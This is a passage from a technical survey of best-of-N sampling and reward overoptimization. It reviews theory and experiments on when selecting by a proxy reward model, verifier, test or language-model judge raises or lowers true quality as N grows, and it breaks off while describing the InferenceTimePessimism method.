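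True quality can fall even if the errors don't favor bad outputs on average, as long as the scores of bad outputs vary more. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that if errors are normal with mean zero, but their spread depends on true reward, selection converges on the level of true reward where the spread is largest. If the worst outputs have the noisiest scores, a large enough N selects the worst outputs. A higher true reward shifts an output's score by a fixed amount, but at extreme scores a wider spread matters far more than any fixed shift. In their simulations, true reward fell by as much as 1.9 standard deviations from its peak and ended below random selection. In one of the failing cases, the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

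Kwa and colleagues give a related example in which only mediocre outputs, those within one standard deviation of the average, have any error. The error is normally distributed and averages zero at every level of quality, but nearly all very high scores go to mediocre outputs. In the limit, expected true reward tends to 1, the top of the mediocre range, because the better outputs in that range need a smaller error to reach a given score. Kwa and colleagues state that it tends to 0. With either value, true reward stops growing, whereas it would grow without limit if the errors were independent of quality.

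Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply the same idea to questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. The reward model then scores a right answer above a wrong one 67% of the time, which is reasonably accurate. Among answers scoring above 0, 63% are right, but the share falls to 50% above 2, 25% above 3, and 0.5% above 5. The higher average score of right answers matters most when N is small, but the wider spread of wrong answers' scores matters more when N is large.

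This pattern may be common. Yano and colleagues used six well-regarded reward models to score 10,000 responses to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers scored higher on average, but for most of the reward models, the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance. That doesn't guarantee that true quality will fall at any practical N, particularly since their prediction assumes that scores remain normally distributed far into the tail.

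### The possible shapes of the curve

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four ways in which true reward can change as N grows. They assume that no two outputs tie and that true reward has upper and lower limits. Their conditions concern the slope at each end of Q, the curve of average true reward by proxy rank.

| As N grows, true reward | Slope of Q at the lowest scores | Slope of Q at the highest scores |
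|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | Zero or positive | Zero or positive |
| Rises, then falls | Positive | Negative |
| Falls, then rises | Negative | Positive |
| Falls immediately | Zero or negative | Zero or negative |

Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that the curve for N can't have more turning points than Q has, so the four shapes are the only possible ones when Q turns at most once. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that they are the only possible shapes for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose that outputs in the bottom half by proxy reward are wrong, those between the median and the top 1% are right, those between the top 1% and the top 0.01% are wrong, and those in the top 0.01% are right. The chance of a right answer rises from 49% at N = 1 to 92% at N = 7, falls to about 6% at N = 500, and climbs back to 63% at N = 10,000.

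The slope at the lowest scores is also an unreliable guide to how the curve begins, because even best-of-2 rarely returns one of the lowest-scoring outputs. The formula for V gives a better test:

V(2) − V(1) = 2 × (covariance of true reward and proxy rank).

A second draw raises average quality exactly when quality and rank have positive covariance, meaning that higher-ranked outputs tend to be better across the whole range. When answers are either right or wrong, Yano and colleagues express this condition as the reward model ranking a right answer above a wrong one more than half the time. In Wahi's example with the common flaw, quality increases with rank in the lower half of outputs but collapses in the upper half. The covariance is negative, so average quality falls from the start as N increases.

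As N grows, V approaches the value of Q at the highest proxy scores. V therefore rises and then falls when the proxy is right on the whole but misleading about the outputs it scores highest. The reverse is also possible. If correct answers have lower scores on average but a wider spread, selection lowers V at small N and eventually raises it at large N.

Real reward models produce several of these shapes. Gui, Shao and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task with automatically checkable answers, using a public collection with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions all involved Python programming. In one, which used Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and fell by 6 percentage points by N = 32. In three others, it fell from the start, by between 8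 and 17 points. One of those three used a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, from the family whose scores had looked thin-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. This fits the view that how errors depend on quality matters more than the tail of the scores. With only 32 responses per prompt, the data can't show whether the curves that were still rising would turn down at a larger N.

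## What decides how large N can be before quality falls?

Quality falls when a reward model misranks its highest-scoring outputs, and it learns to rank outputs from preference data. A reward model trained on more comparisons should therefore withstand stronger selection, as Gao and colleagues found, but they had no formula for this effect. Aouad and colleagues propose one. The achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

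√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used in training and K is the KL divergence from the base policy, in nats.

### Why data limits the gain

The theory starts from a universe of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. Someone picks M pairs of responses without knowing the prompt or the rewards, and an annotator labels the better response in each pair. A policy then sees the prompt and all the labels, and chooses a response. However it chooses, its expected gain over the base policy is at most

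σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The part with K is the σ√(2K) ceiling for normally distributed scores. The part with M takes four steps:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses.
2. On average, at most 2pM of those suit the prompt.
3. Because rewards are independent, the labels reveal nothing about any other response. Choosing one of the others gains nothing on average.
4. The policy therefore can't do better than pick the best of about 2pM responses, even if the labels revealed their exact rewards. The expected maximum of n normal draws is at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean, which gives the limit. The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of falling back on an average response.

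Data and optimization pressure thus limit the gain in the same way. K nats of optimization pressure are roughly enough to pick the best of e^K candidates, but this helps only if the labels contain enough information to distinguish that many candidates.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. Comparing every pair among √(2M) responses takes about M comparisons and gives their complete order. About p√(2M) of these responses suit the prompt, and the policy picks the best one. Since log √M is half of log M, the gain is smaller than the limit by a factor of at most about √2 when M is large. The result has the same form when labels are noisy. Ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win still finds one of nearly the highest quality if there are enough comparisons.

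K should therefore grow like log(pM). For best-of-N selection, K is about log N − 1, so N should grow in proportion to pM. The table shows where the two limits meet.

| Suitable responses with labels (2pM) | Limit on the gain (in σ) | KL divergence where the limits meet (nats) | N at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.19 | 2.40 | 29 |
| 100 | 3.04 | 4.62 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 6.91 | 2,700 |
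| 10,000 | 4.29 | 9.21 | 27,000 |

The theorem predicts a plateau rather than a fall. The proxy reward in the proof is the expected true reward of each response given the labels. With this ideal proxy, the winner's average true reward equals its average proxy reward, so stronger optimization never lowers it. A trained reward model can be much worse than this ideal, and true reward can start to fall well before K reaches log(pM). The rule therefore indicates when more optimization stops being worth the risk, but not when the decline begins.

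### Testing the law

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with newer and larger models. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site. The gold model labeled these responses in pairs, with 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 in all.

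They trained ten proxies of each size on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, computed the average gold score for values of N up to 8,192, and recorded the peak of each curve. They fitted these peaks with formulas of the form a + b × f(M), where a and b are free constants.

For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies with noiseless labels, peak gold score fit √log M, where M is the amount of data, with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Peak quality therefore grows far more slowly than the amount of data. Results were similar with exponential tilting in place of best-of-N selection.

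The evidence for the square root is weaker, because log M alone had an R² of 0.990 on the same data. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, log M fitted the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies better than √log M, with an R² of 0.954 against 0.951. Neither difference was statistically significant. With noiseless labels, √log M fitted the two larger proxies significantly better than log M. The formulas are hard to distinguish because, over this range, √log M plotted against log M departs from a straight line by at most 4% of its total rise.

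It is also somewhat unclear what M measures, because the number of comparisons, the variety of prompts and the length of training all increased together. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, at 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. They trained for one pass with 600 comparisons per update, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest allowed 500. Someone who collects more labels for the same prompts might see a smaller improvement.

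The good fit also doesn't confirm the explanation in the proof. In the theory, labels carry no information about responses outside the compared pairs. The test prompts were all new, so the theory, taken literally, would predict almost no gain on them. Real reward models generalize by learning features that many responses share, such as whether an answer is complete. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of this generalization, but no one can look up its value for a real dataset. The rule therefore gives the rate at which K should grow, but not a value for K.

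The assumption that rewards are normally distributed seems less serious. Gold scores for four sample prompts were all skewed towards low values, and the upper limit holds for any distribution whose tails are no heavier than normal in the sense used earlier. However, the preferences came from a model rather than people. The researchers leave human preferences, more general reward distributions and full policy training to future work.

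The theory also assumes that the comparisons are chosen in advance. A developer could instead collect labels in rounds, each time comparing the outputs that the current reward model scores highest. This would target the errors that matter most at large N, but the law does not predict how much it would help.

### What ten times as much data would buy

Multiplying M by ten adds log 10, or 2.3, to log M. The upper limit then allows another 2.3 nats of optimization, or ten times as many draws. In the construction that compares every pair, the usable divergence grows by only half as much, which allows about three times as many draws. If a reward model trained on 30,000 comparisons gives its best results at N = 500, one trained on 300,000 might do best at an N between 1,600 and 5,000. This estimate is rough because the published fits describe the height of the peak, not the N at which it occurs.

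The height can be predicted with more confidence. Under either formula, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise it less than going from 600 to 300,000 did, by about 30% as much if √log M is right and 37% as much if log M is right.

More data is also less useful at small N. Best-of-16 selection uses 1.84 nats, so its gain can't exceed 1.92σ. Extra comparisons can bring the gain closer to that limit but can't raise the limit.

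### Accuracy matters more for selection than for training

The number of comparisons is only an indirect measure of a reward model's quality. The usual direct measure is accuracy, the share of pairs the model ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that perfect accuracy guarantees the best possible result for best-of-N selection but not for reinforcement learning.

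In best-of-N selection, a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best output in the batch, so no other reward model can pick a better one.

Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the policy's likely outputs, training is slow. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of these scores raised to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

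They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with another reward model as the gold standard. To make a perfectly accurate proxy with low variance, they compressed the gaps between gold scores while preserving their order. Training with this proxy raised the gold score much more slowly than training with proxies that ranked only about 60% to 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly. During the first couple of passes through the data, one imperfect proxy worked better than the gold model. With longer training, the gold score under imperfect proxies leveled off sooner and could fall.

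None of this affects best-of-N selection, which uses only the order of the scores, so a developer choosing a reward model for selection can ignore how spread out the scores are.

A proxy's accuracy still depends on which outputs it is tested on. One proxy, trained only on responses from a public dataset, correctly ranked 76% of pairs from that dataset but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. Another, trained only on the policy's outputs, correctly ranked 63% of the dataset pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs. A test on the public dataset would favor the first proxy, even though best-of-N selects among the policy's outputs, on which the second is more accurate.

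### Do benchmark scores predict best-of-N results?

Developers often compare reward models by their accuracy on public benchmarks. The best evidence for this practice comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. The researchers also used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses on seven other tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Across these models, the correlation between benchmark score and average best-of-16 result was 0.87.

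Benchmark scores were a much weaker guide to the results of reinforcement learning. Among 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for PPO, the one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, also gave the best selection results, but PPO with that model raised the policy's average test score only from 54.1 to 54.5. PPO with a reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark raised it to 60.7. PPO worked poorly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts.

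Two features of the experiment make 0.87 higher than a developer should expect. First, the reward models varied widely in quality, and it is easier to tell a very bad one from a good one than to compare two with similar scores. For example, one reward model scored 66.7 on the benchmark and gave a best-of-16 average of 50.0, while another scored 60.0 and gave 53.6. Second, the researchers chose a fairly weak language model to write the responses, because stronger ones were right too often for the choice among their responses to matter much.

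Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a somewhat weaker relationship in a synthetic experiment. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. They then measured what fraction of the gain available from the gold model each proxy achieved. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO.

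Test accuracy predicted best-of-N results better when the test covered the same subject as the task. Best-of-N results in mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics, but only 0.29 with accuracy on ordinary chat. The pairs that best predicted best-of-N results contained a middling response and a poor one, while those that best predicted PPO results contained a top response and a middling one. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO's stronger optimization. By the same reasoning, a test for selection at large N should concentrate on the best responses.

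Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on outputs from the policy they would be used with. This seems to conflict with the large accuracy gaps that Razin and colleagues measured, but the two studies' reward models may explain the difference. Wen's differed only in how many labels were wrong, which probably made them less accurate on every kind of text. Razin's were trained on different kinds of text, so each was most accurate on the kind it was trained on.

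Accuracy was also a poor guide to overoptimization. Some combinations of proxy and gold model had similar accuracy but very different gold-score curves. As selection became stronger, the gold score barely fell with one gold model but fell noticeably with another for nearly every proxy. The earlier example of a rare flaw shows how this can happen.

More recent results are less favorable to benchmarks. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models match individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.09, 0.09 and 0.26 between three benchmarks' scores and best-of-N results. All the rank correlations it reports are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that it compared only six reward models. With so few models, even 0.26 could easily be due to chance.

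*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models for text about images, each a single linear layer on a frozen vision-language model. Across eight settings with N = 16, benchmark accuracy did not predict which reward model would select better. On a set of hard questions, a reward model built on a 2-billion-parameter model beat one built on an 8-billion-parameter model by 3.6 percentage points, although the smaller model's reward model was slightly less accurate on one benchmark (66.9% against 68.2%).

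Li and colleagues then retrained the linear layer on the language model's own outputs, which automatic checks had labeled as right or wrong. Benchmark accuracy fell to 61.5%, but selection improved. The share of captions that mentioned objects missing from the image was 5.1 points lower among the selected captions than among the language model's default captions. The same check supplied the training labels and measured the result, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of error.

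These findings are compatible with the correlation of 0.87. Li's reward models covered a narrow range of accuracy, where small differences between them could easily matter more than the benchmark score. Li's paper cites an earlier study in which scores on the same benchmark had a correlation above 0.9 with best-of-N accuracy for models that write out their judgments. A benchmark is much more useful for rejecting bad reward models than for choosing among good ones.

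A good result at N = 16 is also weak evidence about quality at N = 1,000, because many of the declines described earlier begin only at larger N. Li and colleagues advise developers to test how well a reward model picks the best of their own policy's samples. With the subset method, developers can also use this test to estimate where quality peaks. The test requires large batches of outputs, but people would need to judge only about 50 per prompt. In a pool of 1,000 outputs, the 50 with the highest proxy rewards supply more than 99% of the winners for any N of 100 or more.

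## Does the same pattern appear with human judges and checkable answers?

The same pattern appears in some settings. Human judges found that summaries improved and then got worse under stronger optimization, and a learned verifier for school mathematics became less useful after a few hundred samples. When a program resamples until a test passes, accuracy usually levels off. Selection by current language models mostly keeps improving up to the largest N tried so far, but that N is small.

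### What people preferred

Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern with human judges in 2020, two years before Gao and colleagues measured it with a gold model. They trained summarization policies by reinforcement learning against an early version of their reward model, using a range of KL penalties so that some policies were optimized much more strongly than others. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse. With enough optimization, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

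In a best-of-N experiment with up to 2,048 summaries per post, quality as judged by labelers peaked earlier and at a much lower level when summaries were selected by ROUGE than when they were selected by any of the three reward models. It also seemed to decline much faster after the peak. ROUGE was a weak measure even without selection, agreeing with labelers on only about 57% of pairs of unselected summaries.

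The reward models may have stayed reliable under more optimization partly because their training data included summaries that an earlier reward model had picked from 8, 64 and 512 draws. Labelers had therefore already been able to correct some of that model's common mistakes.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that labelers judged summaries from best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning to be of similar quality when the two methods had the same average proxy reward, even though reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence to reach it. This gives some support from human judges to Gao and colleagues' later finding that proxy reward is a better basis than KL divergence for comparing the two methods.

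WebGPT shows only the rising part of the curve. According to OpenAI, even best-of-4 gave a significant boost, and best-of-64 reached the 68% preference rate reported earlier. Labelers also preferred the best-of-64 answers 56% of the time over answers that people had written using the same browser. The model had learned to browse by imitating those people, and imitation alone would not usually take it past 50%, so selection probably added something the labelers valued.

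In a separate test with citations removed, new contractors given minimal instructions preferred the model's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. But N = 64 is only 3.2 nats of optimization pressure, so human preference could still decline at larger N.

Human preference is also a proxy. WebGPT's labelers judged factual accuracy mostly by checking each answer against the references the model had collected. Nakano and colleagues warned that this encourages a model to pick references that labelers find convincing, even if those references don't fairly reflect the evidence.

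### A learned verifier for mathematics

A mathematics problem with a known answer avoids this difficulty, because a program can check the final answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used best-of-N selection on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that they had hired contractors to write:

1. They trained a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to write solutions.
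2. They drew 100 solutions to each training problem and labeled each as right or wrong by its final answer.
3. They trained a second model of the same size, the verifier, to predict these labels.
4. For each test problem, they drew new solutions and returned the one that the verifier scored highest.

With 100 solutions per problem, this method slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Accuracy rose up to 400 solutions, or about 5 nats, and then declined. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Like the rare flaw in the earlier example, such a solution might seldom appear among 100 draws but often among 3,000.

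They didn't examine the winning solutions to confirm this, but another of their results fits the explanation. Taking a majority vote among the highest-scoring solutions worked better than returning the top one. The vote worked best among the top three to five of 100 solutions, and among roughly the top 30 of 3,200. A few wrong solutions with very high scores can't win such a vote unless they agree on an answer.

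The verifier also learned from imperfect labels, since some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A large solution generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which suggests that the verifier relied on fairly crude signs of correctness.

### Finding a correct answer and recognizing it

Best-of-N selection succeeds on a problem only if at least one sample is correct and the selector picks a correct one. If each sample is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of N is correct is

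1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each sample independently has a 1% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct is 63% at N = 100 and 99.3% at N = 500. This chance is the success rate of a perfect selector, and it never falls as N grows.

The average success rate over many problems rises more slowly than the formula suggests, because some problems are much harder than others. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

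*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that drawing more samples can produce correct solutions to more problems while barely improving the answers selected. The researchers drew 10,000 solutions to each of these problems from the same model. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct solution from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then tried three ways of choosing an answer: the highest reward-model score, a majority vote, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised the share of problems answered correctly from 40.5% to 41.4%.

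Majority voting was bound to level off because it converges on the model's most common answer, which a rare correct solution can't change. The reward model could in principle have found the rare solutions. On GSM8K, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, including most of the solutions to problems the model rarely solved. Most of the correct answers were therefore not lucky guesses, and a better verifier would have had valid reasoning to detect.

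Newer verifiers do much better on some tasks. Iyengar analyzed published scores from Weaver, a system that combines many imperfect verifiers, for solutions written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Picking the highest-scoring solution gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, another set of competition problems, for N between 4 and 64. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same method reached only about 43%, worse than filtering answers with a single call to a language-model judge (46% to 49%).

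Where a reliable automatic check exists, it can capture nearly all of the gain from sampling. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so resampling until it accepts works as well as a perfect selector. Software tests are less reliable. Brown and colleagues raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's success rate on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, from 15.9% with one attempt per problem to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. However, Brown and colleagues used the same tests to select attempts and to grade them, so a wrong program that passed counted as a success.

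The tests also gave inconsistent results for the same program in 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems. CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems, 122 of which had reference solutions in Python. For 35 of those 122, the tests rejected reference solutions that were supposedly correct.

### Resampling until a test passes

Suppose 5% of a model's answers are correct, and a test passes every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, all 500 correct ones pass, and so do 475 of the 9,500 wrong ones. A passing answer is therefore correct with probability 500/975, or 51.3%.

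A program that resamples until something passes always returns an answer of this kind, so its answer is right 51.3% of the time whether it needed one attempt or a thousand. A higher limit on N only makes it more likely that some answer passes. Iyengar gives the general formula for the chance of returning a correct answer:

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where a is the probability that a single answer is both correct and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted. Here a is 5% and s is 9.75%.

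| N | At least one answer is correct | At least one answer passes | Program returns a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 9.8% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 64.2% | 32.9% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 87.1% | 44.7% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 99.4% | 51.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | nearly 100% | 51.3% |

Passing the test multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the ratio of the test's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. In this example, the odds start at 1 to 19 and the ratio is 100%/5% = 20, so the odds after a pass are 20 to 19. For 90% of passing answers to be correct, the ratio would have to be 171, which means accepting no more than about 0.6% of wrong answers. If the model were weaker and only 1% of its answers were correct, just 17% of the answers that passed the original test would be correct.

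False rejections matter less than false acceptances. If the test never accepts a wrong answer, rejecting half of the correct ones only means that the program has to draw about twice as many answers. If the test also accepts some wrong answers, false rejections lower the ceiling. In the example, rejecting half of the correct answers would reduce it from 51% to 34%.

The curve levels off rather than falls because a pass/fail test limits the optimization pressure, measured as KL divergence. The test accepts 9.75% of outputs, so selecting with it can never apply more than log(1/0.0975), or 2.3 nats, of optimization. Once nearly every batch contains a passing answer, drawing more samples adds almost no pressure. With a graded score, selection would continue among the passing answers and could favor the wrong ones.

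Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling for real programs. They sampled solutions to HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks, and accepted those that passed the benchmarks' original tests. They then checked the accepted programs against much more thorough hidden tests. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and fail the hidden ones. For some models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unselected program from GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have let them match it. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

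Iyengar reports what looks like the opposite trend on HumanEval. The original tests accept 1.5% of incorrect programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because they use different denominators. A strong model's mistakes are subtler and pass more often, but it makes fewer of them. For example, if the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, these acceptance rates would make about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

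### Language models as judges

Many tasks have no tests, and developers increasingly ask a language model to pick the best output. One way to measure such a judge is by the share of the possible improvement it achieves, where 0% means its picks are no better than an unselected output and 100% means it always picks the best one.

| Task | N | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Software issues (SWE-bench Verified), GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 78% |
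| Web research (a subset of BrowseComp), Nemotron 3.5 Super | 3 | about 70% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench V2), GPT-5.5 | 5 | 38% |
| Chatbot conversations, each answer scored separately | 4 | 21% |
| Chatbot conversations, answers compared in pairs | 2 | 61% |

The first row comes from *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), in which language models first checked each proposed fix and then compared the ones that passed in pairs. This raised the success rate from 67.0% to 76.4%, and a perfect selector would have reached 79.0%. In 89% of the remaining failures, all eight attempts were wrong, so a better judge would have helped much less than better attempts.

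In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the model judged its own attempts. Selecting by these judgments recovered most of the possible gain on web research but added only 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points on three versions of SWE-bench. The command-line result described earlier is from Kwok and colleagues.

The chatbot figures come from Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. Across 5,000 prompts, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Much of that correlation came from differences between prompts, but best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly recovered much of the lost information.

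Choosing from a larger set is harder. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether judges could pick a verified piece of research over versions with known failures. The judges were less accurate with four to seven flawed alternatives than with one. Some drop is inevitable, because the good version has to beat every alternative. The drop was largest when the judges had to compare several long records of an agent's work.

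Asking more judges doesn't necessarily help, because they often make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine raises the ceiling on accuracy only if it increases acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than acceptance of wrong ones. On MATH-500, the vote increased acceptance of correct answers by a factor of 1.03 and of wrong answers by a factor of 1.05, and accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, it reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points at N = 64.

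A judge can also do worse than majority voting. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), with eight candidate answers per question, combining a judge's ranking with the frequency of each answer beat majority voting by about 7 percentage points. The gain came from questions where the correct answer was in the minority. When most candidates were correct, letting the judge decide lowered accuracy by 3.2 points.

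Several experiments have tested judges at increasing values of N. In *FineVerify* (2026), a model checked candidate answers to difficult search questions against a list of narrower sub-questions. Accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16. Another method, which gave the model all the candidates and asked for a combined answer, stopped improving at 12.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that gains on open-ended tasks rose steadily from 7.8 points at N = 4 to 17.2 at N = 40. This evidence is weaker because another language model graded the winners. One of the two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, belongs to the same family as the grader, GPT-OSS-120B, and may share its biases.

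*SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favorable results. It had judges approve or reject complete runs by AI agents, then picked at random among the approved runs. An unselected run succeeded 22.9% of the time. With ten runs to choose from, the selected run succeeded 22.3% of the time with GPT-5.2 as the judge, 29.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 33.9% with an agent that could inspect the files. Giving the same agent detailed instructions on what to inspect, refined using earlier mistakes, raised this to 45.5%.

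As the theory predicts, GPT-5.2 approved 47% of successful runs and 51% of failed ones on the benchmark's test cases, so its approval was slight evidence of failure.

The agent without instructions did best with five runs and then declined, as did a majority vote of three judges. These declines could easily be due to chance. Each figure comes from 14 tasks with eight repeats, and the repeats drew from the same small pools of runs.

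### When the curve falls, levels off or keeps rising

With a perfect check, the success rate rises with N until the program has solved every problem the model can solve at all. Iyengar proves that if a pass-or-fail check makes mistakes, the chance of returning a correct answer still never falls as N grows, provided the program returns nothing when no answer passes. This chance levels off at the share of accepted answers that are correct.

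The value of the results can still fall with more attempts if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Suppose a correct program is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and no program 0, and the test accepts every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. Half of the problems are easy, with 50% of attempts correct, and half are hard, with 1% correct. After a few attempts, nearly all the easy problems have an accepted program, and most of those programs are correct. Further attempts mainly produce accepted programs for the hard problems, and 83% of those are wrong. The average value per problem peaks at 0.36 with four attempts, then declines towards 0.12.

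Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern on HumanEval when they penalized wrong programs that passed the tests. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation. When the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts for some weak models was zero.

When a graded score is used to select outputs, even the share of correct answers can fall as N grows, because the highest-scoring outputs may be correct less often than those with good but lower scores. Accuracy with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier peaked at 400 samples, while accuracy with the selection methods that Brown and colleagues tested mostly leveled off at around 100.

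The recent experiments with language-model judges used at most 64 samples, or 3.2 nats. Their rising curves are weak evidence that these judges would withstand stronger selection, because Cobbe and colleagues' verifier was also still improving at 64 samples.

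## Can selection be changed so that a larger N does no harm?

A developer who sees quality fall at a large N can draw fewer outputs, but a small batch often misses the best outputs the base policy can produce. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this tradeoff and proposes a selection method with a second setting, so that N no longer controls both how many outputs the program examines and how hard it optimizes.

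### One setting with two effects

Their theory compares best-of-N selection with a better policy, the target. The loss is the target's expected true reward minus that of best-of-N selection, and it depends on two quantities. The first, ε², is the average squared difference between proxy and true reward over the base policy's outputs. The second, C, is the factor by which the target raises an output's probability relative to the base policy, averaged over the target's outputs. A smaller C means that the base policy covers the target's outputs better. If the base policy answers correctly 10% of the time, and the target returns only those correct answers in their original proportions, C is 10.

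If rewards lie between 0 and R, and N is large enough relative to C, the loss is at most a constant times

R × C × log(R/ε) / N + √(N × ε²).

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an output as good as the target's. The second grows, for the following reason:

1. Best-of-N selection multiplies the probability of any output by at most N.
2. The average squared error among selected outputs is therefore at most N × ε².
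3. An average error is never larger than the square root of the average squared error, so the selected outputs' scores are wrong by at most √(N × ε²) on average.

The table evaluates both terms for R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, with the unknown constant set to 1.

| N | Missing good outputs | Exposure to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 440 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
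| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bound is useless at N = 10,000 because no loss can exceed 1. The constant is unknown, so the table shows the shape of the trade-off but not the N at which a real system would peak.

This is an upper limit, so the actual loss could be smaller. But Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss grows roughly like √(N × ε²). They also prove that for every N there is a case with good coverage in which best-of-N selection loses at least about ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. The lowest worst-case loss that any method could achieve has a lower limit, √(C × ε²)/4, which is proportional to ε. If better training reduced ε by a factor of 1,000, this limit would also fall by a factor of 1,000, but the best-of-N limit would fall only by a factor of 100.

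Best-of-N selection avoids this disadvantage when the target raises the probability of each of its outputs by a similar factor. The first term then shrinks exponentially with N, so a moderate N is enough to find good outputs and the second term stays small. A target that returns correct answers in their original proportions meets this condition.

### Putting a limit on each output's advantage

Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, adds a setting β that controls caution. It has four steps:

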